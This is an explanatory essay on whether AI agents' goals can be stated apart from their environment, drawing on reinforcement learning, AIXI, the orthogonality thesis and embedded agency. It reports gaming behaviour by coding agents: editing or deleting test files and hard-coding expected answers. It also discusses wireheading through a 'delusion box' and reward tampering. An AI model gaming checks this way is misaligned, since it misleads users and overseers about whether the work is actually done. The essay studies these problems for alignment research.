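# Can an AI agent's goals be specified apart from the environment that sustains it?

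## What separating an agent from its environment means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Chess programs, warehouse robots, and language models that edit files are all agents. Researchers usually describe an agent and its goal separately from its environment. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly take this division for granted. They argue about which goal to give an agent, and mostly assume that someone could write the goal down without also describing the machine that will pursue it.

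Some biologists and philosophers think a living thing's goals can't be described separately from its surroundings. They argue that an animal's goals come from the way it keeps itself alive in those surroundings. Whether something similar holds for AI agents depends a good deal on what "separately" means, and the word can refer to at least three claims.

### The agent–environment interface

The standard model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, lay it out in discrete time steps. At step t the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, S_t, and selects an action, A_t. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward R_{t+1}, along with a new state, S_{t+1}. The exchange produces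 a sequence:

S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, …

The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what has happened so far. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximizing the expected total reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

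Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors, arm and sensors. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even if it happens physically inside the robot, because it "defines the task facing the agent". The agent can still know about what lies outside the boundary. It may have a complete description of the reward rule, for example, and still face a hard problem. The model puts the reward computation out of the agent's reach by definition, but whether it is out of reach in a particular machine depends on how that machine was built.

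A utility function differs from a reward function, though people often confuse the two. It ranks possible histories or states of the world by giving each a number, and it needs no signal from the environment to the agent. For example, if the goal is a program that sorts lists of names, a utility function can assign 1 to every history that ends with a program that sorts any list correctly and 0 to all the others, even though nobody has a device that could check every list. A reward function for the same job has to run on some device, so it can only count what that device detects, such as ten sample lists coming out in order.

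In practice, researchers separate an agent's goal from its world by splitting the model into an environment and a task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its states, available actions and transition rule. It defines a task by a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor for later rewards, and a time horizon. One maze can then support many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. A task such as grasping a cup can also stay the same while the friction changes.

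The mathematics helps less in deciding which side is the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define the interface as a pair of finite sets, actions and observations, with at least two members each. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent maps histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment maps histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Swapping the two sets therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. When two chess programs play each other, for example, each one's moves are the other's observations, and either can be called the environment. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) has a similar symmetry, though it drops the time steps and pairs a set of options for the agent with a set of ways the environment could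 be. Shrinking the agent's set represents a commitment to certain options, and shrinking the environment's set represents an assumption about the world.

Abel and colleagues' definitions contain no reward, so nothing in them indicates which side has a purpose. Someone has to specify that by declaring one of the signals a reward or by assigning a utility function to one side.

### What a present-day AI agent consists of

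Most of the agents in commercial use in 2026 run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model is a function without memory, so anything that has happened since training must be included in each new input. To carry a task through, the model therefore needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. In the loop described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

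Usage varies. Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "harness" for the whole layer, because a running system keeps reassembling the scaffold anyway. They divide it into eight components:

- planning
- context and memory
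- tools
- standing instructions
- a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach
- permissions
- checks on output
- a runtime that handles retries and timeouts

Their definition of the harness excludes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the code the agent works on. They concede that the boundary is "not always sharp". Developers train models together with particular harnesses, and some coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses.

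The policy belongs to the model and harness together. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile software tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so some of the gap may reflect differences in spending. Still, the same weights yield different policies in different software. The scorer can also be part of the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe designs in which a single language model, under three different prompts, chooses the action, predicts the next state and assigns the reward. The interface separates these roles, but the same weights perform all three.

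Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, represent the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task. U supplies the objective, and H includes credentials and cost limits. None of the four terms covers the electricity or whoever pays to rent the hardware. Both are part of the agent's upkeep, meaning everything it depends on to keep running: power, hardware, stored weights, money, and operators.

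Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes what happens when the systems that sustain an agent fail. The company's engineers first put an agent's log, harness and workspace in one container, an isolated compartment on a server, so when a container failed, the session was lost. They then moved the log outside. Now a container failure registers as a failed tool call, and the harness can start a new container. If the harness itself crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The task can therefore continue after the loss of nearly every part that was working on it, as long as the log is intact.

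### A coding agent on a rented server

The rest of the argument uses one example, in which a user rents a server and installs a coding agent, a system that reads files, writes and runs code, and issues commands. Such agents are now ordinary tools. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists used them regularly. The model's weights are in a provider's data center, and the harness runs on the rented server. The agent's folder holds the unfinished program, a test file that runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results with expected answers, and a memory file where the agent leaves notes for later sessions. The agent also has credentials for the user's code repository and the account with the model provider, and a budget of $50 for server time and model calls. The user types, "Make the program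 pass its tests, and do not change the test file."

An observation here is the text a command returns, and an action is the next command. The agent need not receive a reward while it works. But developers train models on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and the user relies on the same kind of check to accept the work, so the test file serves as the scorer.

Researchers have built nearly this set-up. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script to run them, all of which the agents could edit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adds an instruction to leave the test file alone. In some of its tasks, the tests require two different outputs for the same input, so no legitimate solution can pass them all.

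### Three kinds of independence

A goal has **independence of statement** if someone can write it down without describing the agent's own boundary or upkeep. "Every test in the file passes" qualifies, since it would read the same if a human programmer had the job. "Make the tests pass without changing yourself" does not, because nobody can apply it without first deciding what counts as part of the agent. If the agent's memory file counts, then writing a note in it breaks the rule. If the file does not count, the agent could fill it with new standing instructions for its later sessions and still comply.

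**Independence of mechanism** means that the agent can't influence whatever encodes and scores its goal. The coding agent's goal doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can write to the test file. The user's prohibition doesn't fix this because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, such an instruction is text the model reads, and enforcement needs a control outside the model's discretion. Changing the scoring mechanism to raise the score is a form of reward tampering.

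An agent that can change its own tests may not do so, however. Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial agents, with models from 2025, on 145 problems whose tests were fair. One agent, Gemini CLI, altered the test script in 0.7% of runs and deleted test files in another 3.4%, apparently tidying up after correct solutions. The other two never touched the files. On nine further problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers, none of the agents edited a test file, but they wrote expected answers straight into the program in four, three and two cases. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the cases illustrate a separate fault, which is that passing these tests was not quite what the user wanted. An agent that copies in the answers satisfies the goal exactly as written and leaves the scorer intact, so locking the test file would not have helped.

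**Independence of upkeep** means that the goal stays the same regardless of what the agent needs to keep running. If the user cuts the budget from $50 to $5, the agent should run the tests less often and perhaps try a cheaper approach first. This changes its plan but not its goal, so the goal meets the condition.

In an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a battery-powered robot collects soda cans. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and people have to rescue it. The designer includes this penalty to make upkeep part of the goal. Without it, searching on a low battery would earn more than going home to recharge, because in the model people rescue a stranded robot and it starts again with a full charge. If the robot ran on mains power, that part of its reward function would no longer apply.

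Variants of the coding agent's goal come apart in the same way:

| Goal | Statement | Mechanism | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass; the test file is in the agent's folder | Independent | Dependent: the agent can edit the file | Independent |
| All tests pass; the user runs the tests on another machine | Independent | Independent, unless the agent's credentials open that machine | Independent |
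| All tests pass and the agent leaves itself unchanged; the user checks both from another machine | Dependent: is the memory file part of the agent? | Independent, on the same condition | Independent |
| All tests pass, minus a penalty if the agent's server shuts down for lack of money; another machine keeps score | Dependent: the goal names the agent's own server | Independent, on the same condition | Dependent: a free server removes the penalty |

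The table leaves out the most contested combination, in which the goal's wording ignores upkeep but the agent's behavior is shaped by it. In a small example from Anthropic's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The goal may have stayed fixed while the model misjudged how much room it had left, or training may have produced a further aim, which no user had asked for, of finishing before the space ran out. The behavior alone doesn't settle which. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't show this behavior under the same harness, so it isn't inevitable in agents that run on limited context.

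Researchers disagree about goals and environments along these same lines. Those who defend separate goals, including most people who work with the standard model, hold that a goal is distinct from the machine that pursues it, even if the scorer is hard to protect in practice. Theorists of embedded agency answer that a real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on and reasons about, so no place to keep the goal is guaranteed to be outside its influence. Researchers also disagree about the boundary itself, which some expect to find in the world and others regard as a choice made for a purpose. The tradition of autopoiesis, which *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to AI, holds that real goals arise in systems that produce and maintain themselves, whereas designers impose the goals of present AI from outside. Followers of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen require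 "closure to efficient causation", which means roughly that a system itself makes everything inside it that makes something else. *A Matter of Time* (2026) builds on that condition to define goal-directedness as a bias toward keeping such an organization viable.

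## The case for stating goals separately

In the coding agent example, the user typed one sentence about a program and its tests, without mentioning the server, the budget or the model. People who defend stating goals separately think designers can write any goal this way. Much of their case comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice.

### Goals as preferences

According to the reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximizing expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference among histories, or among lotteries whose outcomes are histories. Goals of this kind "make no reference to the environment". The environment only determines which histories are possible and how likely they are.

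They then require the preference to meet four conditions. It must compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good. If lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a preference meets these conditions exactly when ranking the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function gives the same order.

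Reward arrives one step at a time, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which is that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. A preference meets all five conditions if and only if the value of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and r(t) is a reward that depends on that step alone.

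Many sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose the user wants a program that passes as many tests as possible, provided its expected running time stays within 10 seconds. Plan A's program passes 8 tests in 10 seconds, and plan B's passes 10 tests in 12 seconds. B breaks the limit, so the user prefers A. Now give each plan a 50% chance of producing an empty file instead, which passes no tests and takes no time. A then averages 4 tests in 5 seconds, and B averages 5 tests in 6 seconds. Both are now within the limit, so the user prefers B, which violates the coin-flip condition. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints don't always fit the hypothesis.

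Other papers have found further gaps in what rewards can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent values that can't be compared or measured on one scale. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments, no reward that depends only on the current step can express the task. In one example, an agent in a two-state world must act differently in the two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

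None of these failures involves the agent's body or power supply. The goal about running time is clear in English, and a human programmer could accept it unchanged, but it can't be reduced to a single expected total. The reward hypothesis could therefore be false even if an agent's goals can be stated separately from the environment that sustains it.

Defining goals over histories is more of a problem for the defenders, because a history consists of the agent's own observations and actions. A goal about histories therefore already depends on where the agent's inputs begin. Bowling and colleagues offer a second version, in which the preference is over what the designer observes and the designer sends the agent a reward. The goal then no longer depends on the agent's sensors, but the agent depends on the designer's signal.

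### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and it separates the goal from everything else about as cleanly as anyone has managed. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line. In shorter notation, it is:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × w(a_1 e_1 … a_m e_m)

Here e_i stands for what the environment returns at step i, an observation together with the reward r_i. The last factor, w, is the weight of a whole history. It is the sum of the weights of all computer programs that might be the environment, meaning those that would produce exactly the history's observations and rewards when given its actions. A program of n bits weighs 2^(−n). The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the final step, m. The sums average over what the environment might return,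 and the maxima that alternate with them pick the best action at each later step.

Suppose AIXI is at its last step and can go left or right. Infinitely many programs fit any history, but for simplicity, assume that only two fit this one. The first is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and it gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The second is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32, and it gives a reward of 0 for left and 3 for right.

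- Left: (1 × 1/8) + (0 × 1/32) = 4/32
- Right: (0 × 1/8) + (3 × 1/32) = 3/32

AIXI goes left. If the second program paid 5 for right, right would score 5/32 and AIXI would bet on the less likely program.

In AIXI's formula, the sum of rewards in square brackets is the entire goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced that sum with any continuous utility function over histories and proved that an optimal policy still exists. (Continuity rules out cases where no policy is best, such as a prize that grows each time the agent delays claiming it.) They think alignment may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function", which their version of AIXI has.

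Another of their examples concerns upkeep. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. The agent therefore avoids the dangerous action even though its reward function has no term for survival. The need to stay in operation affects the agent's plan without changing its goal, as independence of upkeep requires.

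But this result depends on counting everything after the end as zero. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the two policies worth −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may end it. If the interaction could never end, subtracting 3 would not change which policy is better. A designer who writes down a sum of rewards has therefore put a value on the agent's shutdown, perhaps without noticing. Wyeth and Hutter argue more generally that if termination means death, the utility function has to assign values to histories that stop. They also develop an alternative in which the missing probability represents ignorance rather than death.

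No computer can run AIXI, because its definition isn't computable. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is optimal only in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. Researchers have built approximations, and Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker by trial and error without knowing the rules. AIXI also acts on its world from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to a person playing a video game.

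### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known argument that goals can vary freely. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

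Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short version of the argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a system can answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action would produce. If it is connected to motors so that it performs whichever action yields the most, it becomes an agent that seeks paperclips. If the question is about digits of pi instead, much the same knowledge serves a different goal.

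Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might never decide that paperclips aren't worth the trouble. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support this, but Bostrom argues that his thesis doesn't need it. A strong enough standing desire could override any motivation that comes from a belief, or an intelligent system might never form the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary person who cares about future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. That exception may well be irrational, but the person could still plan superbly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that good goals won't appear on their own as systems get smarter, so designers have to supply them.

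The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. The difference matters when an agent depends on its environment to keep running. If operators shut down every system that wants to count sand, such systems won't last long in that environment, however coherent their goal is.

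In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) objects that intelligence may be inseparable from the rest of a mind. Research on embodied cognition suggests that human thought depends heavily on the body and the emotions, and that even abstract concepts build on bodily ones. Mitchell sees no support in psychology or neuroscience for a "pure rationality" separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives. The paperclip story also seems to require a machine that is superintelligent but lacks basic common sense, which Mitchell finds doubtful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and scenarios like the paperclip one are "highly unrealistic".

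Bostrom's reply, in a footnote, is that his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy. Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, whose abilities and motives evolved together, so it can show that the two are entangled in one kind of mind but not that they must be in every kind. Coding agents do skilled work without a body, which also counts against the idea that intelligence needs one. Bostrom therefore has the stronger argument about what is possible.

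But a claim about possibility gives little guidance about what a particular trained system will pursue. A developer who trains a model on human writing may get abilities and values together, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with that. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers how many goals an AI could settle on if it revised its own goal. The orthogonality thesis suggests it could settle on nearly any goal. A strong form of moral realism, on which a superintelligence would discover and adopt the true morality, suggests only one. The number could also lie somewhere in between, in which case designers could still choose a goal, but from fewer options.

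### One instruction for many machines

Engineers have more ordinary reasons to keep goals separate. The user's sentence about the tests works on a rented server or a laptop, and the user can switch to another company's model without editing it. The user can also read the sentence before anything runs and fix any mistakes without retraining the model.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a system keeps a structured record of where each goal came from, what priority it has, who authorized it, what limits apply and what counts as finishing. The system can use this record to spot conflicts between goals, detect unauthorized changes and determine what evidence would show that the work is done. Several agents can consult the same record. Someone still has to decide which values the system ought to have.

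The same instruction doesn't guarantee the same behavior. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four mainstream models on the same value conflicts in two forms, multiple-choice questions and tasks to carry out as agents. The same model often showed very different priorities in the two. Some of the difference may be the familiar gap between what a respondent says and does, since the format changed along with the software. Either way, the goal is still stated separately, but a designer who reads it, or asks the model about its values, doesn't yet know what the agent will do.

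### Utility over a model of the world

A more basic weakness of reward-based goals is that they concern a signal. According to Hibbard's summary of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a reward-maximizing agent will alter its environment to get reward whether or not it does what its designers wanted. Dewey instead proposes an agent that starts out unsure which utility function to maximize and treats its experience as evidence about the answer.

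*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses a related problem from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. If the agent estimates that the box works with probability p, and honest effort earns an average reward of 0.6 out of 1, then using the box is worth at least p and not using it is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p). At p = 0.9, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.64, so the agent uses the box.

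In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of the environment from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the state of that model. In his main example, the environment has three on–off variables, s, r and v, which change at every step by fixed rules, except that the rule for s gives the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches r. Since r takes the value s had one step earlier, the agent does well by watching s. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer see s and has to rely on predictions, which gradually become less accurate because of the 1% errors. Hibbard proves that this agent leaves the box off.

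*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the actual state of the world, rather than on its observations. But if its utility depends on the reward it receives, a delusion that fixes the reward at its maximum gives it as much utility as success would.

For the coding agent, this is the difference between wanting a correct program and wanting the word "passed" on the screen. The first goal concerns the program and doesn't depend on how the agent receives information, so it comes closer than a reward does to being stated independently of the environment.

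Hibbard acknowledges that the results are examples, with no proof for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing by deluding itself. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Given the goal "John Smith is healthy", the agent must find things in its model that correspond to John Smith and to health. If it finds neither, it fails or keeps looking.

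### When the description changes

Even a successful match may not last. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the agent can't plan until the goal is redefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that exist in a model. AIXI avoids such crises because its rewards are inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

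De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each state in the new model, a function φ gives the probabilities that it corresponds to each of the old states. The new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. It translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It makes a similar comparison for what the agent would see. The best pair has the smallest total mismatch.

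De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation came out as follows:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
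| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand cell keeps its value of 1, the others keep 0, and the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third cell. Under the same translation, the new cell 4 has utility 1 and the new cell 3 about 0.5, so the agent goes to cell 4. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left end". Both phrases describe the same cell in the four-cell corridor, so the original utility function doesn't determine which one the designer meant.

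De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The search also stopped at several different answers, and the corridor result was the best of ten runs.

For the question of separate goals, the method's most important limit is its assumption that the agent's sensors and motors never change. The method compares two models by what each predicts the agent will see after each action it can take. The sensors and motors therefore connect the old model to the new one, so even a goal that never mentioned the agent can't be carried over to the new model without a description of the agent.

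A defender can answer that this is specific to one algorithm. People handle such small crises by going back to what they originally wanted. If the user's project moves to a new testing system with no close equivalent of the old test file, the user can say which checks now count. The new instruction needn't mention the agent either, but someone has to give it.

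## Embedded agency: where the separation fails in theory

De Blanc's assumption that sensors and motors never change is safe for AIXI, which exists only as a formula, but not for a physical machine, because the world can alter or break any of the machine's parts. Theorists of embedded agency study how the standard model fails for such machines. Most still regard the model as a useful idealization, and several of their proposals are modified versions of AIXI.

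### Inside and outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and AIXI is their main example.

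The coding agent is in Emmy's position, since one of its own commands could change or delete the harness it acts through.

Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four overlapping areas. The first is decision theory. Alexei can compare what each button would do. Emmy takes only one action, and her choice is a fact about her world, so she needs a way to work out what would happen if she did something else. If she is certain that she won't take an action, the usual formula for its expected value divides by zero.

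In a toy case, an agent that knows its own program takes a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If a proof of it existed, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

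Practical AI agents don't choose actions by searching for proofs like these. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that theorists can't yet say in general what it means for an agent inside its world to pick the best action.

The second area is world models. Emmy can't store an exact description of a world that contains her, so none of her hypotheses is exactly true. Many guarantees about learning assume that one of them is. De Blanc's ontological crises are also problems with world models.

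In the third area, delegation, an agent builds a more capable successor, or turns itself into one, and wants the successor to keep its goal. The coding agent faces a mild version of this when it writes notes that its later sessions will follow. In the fourth area, subsystems, an agent that wants to save the world might assign part of itself to make money, and that part might recommend plans that make money but ruin the world. An agent can also create such a part by accident, since a search through a large enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own goals.

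Despite these problems, a goal can still be written down. "Every test passes" means the same thing whether Alexei or Emmy has the job, so independence of statement still holds. But Emmy has nowhere outside her world to keep the goal, so independence of mechanism is no longer guaranteed by definition.

### The anvil problem

AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose every future action and that nothing in the environment can change this. But a machine running an approximation of AIXI would have a processor and memory that a falling anvil could crush. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces this objection to a 2008 comment by Yudkowsky, who wrote that AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

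*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues, in a dialogue with an imaginary defender, that training the agent to be careful doesn't solve the problem. If a person punishes the agent a little each time it approaches a cliff, the agent will notice the person's hand moving toward the punishment button. It may correctly infer that nobody will punish it when the person is away, and then test what lies over the edge. The defender also suggests a sensor that reports the state of the agent's own transistors. The agent would learn to predict its readings, but it still couldn't consider that damage to those transistors would change how it makes decisions.

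The defender then proposes adding hypotheses in which the agent's inputs stop. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces a long, varied history and then halts is more complicated than one that reproduces it and continues, so the agent would rarely expect its inputs to stop.

However, AIXI already has hypotheses like this. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, and prove that AIXI values its options exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent seek its own death.

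But AIXI is bad at learning about this danger from experience. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death at each step, which is 50% in the first and zero in the second. Each step that AIXI survives halves the weight of the first hypothesis relative to the second. After ten steps the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of safety, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true. Only AIXI's death could be evidence of the risk, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it follows shrinks toward zero, although it may still expect a jump off a cliff to be fatal if it has never jumped.

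AIXI can expect its inputs to end, but it can't represent an event in the world that changes the way it chooses. The usual statement of the anvil problem, that AIXI can't represent its own destruction, is therefore a little too strong.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example in which the agent doesn't die. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, "hardened AIXI", that recalculates at every step what it should have done so far. It can then treat any difference between those actions and its actual ones as an effect of the environment.

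The variant keeps the same goal of collecting reward. AIXI's mistake in the radioactive room is about its upkeep, and better predictions would correct it. A coding agent with a well-stated goal of passing the tests might make the same kind of mistake. If it ran short of disk space, it might delete the largest folder on the server, which happens to hold its harness.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of AI alignment, had assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it, so they did one. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts, meaning the observations and rewards that the environment returns. It treats its actions as given. Joint AIXI applies a single distribution, ξ, to the whole record of actions and percepts,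 a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, and predicts the next percept by conditioning on everything before it:

ξ(e_t | a_1 e_1 … a_t) = ξ(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) / ξ(a_1 e_1 … a_t)

As in AIXI, ξ is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, but the agent's actions now change the weights. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally weighted hypotheses about its world. Under one, it goes left 90% of the time in this situation, and under the other, 10%. If it goes left, the weights become 90% and 10%. Ordinary AIXI's weights would stay at 50% each, because it learns nothing about the world from choosing an action. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what taking it would reveal.

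Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so none of the hypotheses correctly describes where its actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter therefore have no useful guarantee about the actions and assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

They then test the predictor on about the simplest environment there is. The action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. Yet for some action sequences, the probability the joint predictor gives the copied bit never settles near 1, and the probability it gives the whole run of correct copies falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps the latter probability above a fixed positive number. The joint predictor fails, roughly, because each hypothesis in its mixture must also predict the actions, so one that copies perfectly but predicts the actions badly keeps losing weight.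 No computer program could generate the sequences that cause the failure.

The positive result depends on normalization, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. Suppose the joint predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001. The remaining 0.399 is the probability that the sequence ends there. Dividing by the sum of the two bits' probabilities, 0.601, raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with normalization, the predictor learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The probability it gives to the actual next percept approaches 1.

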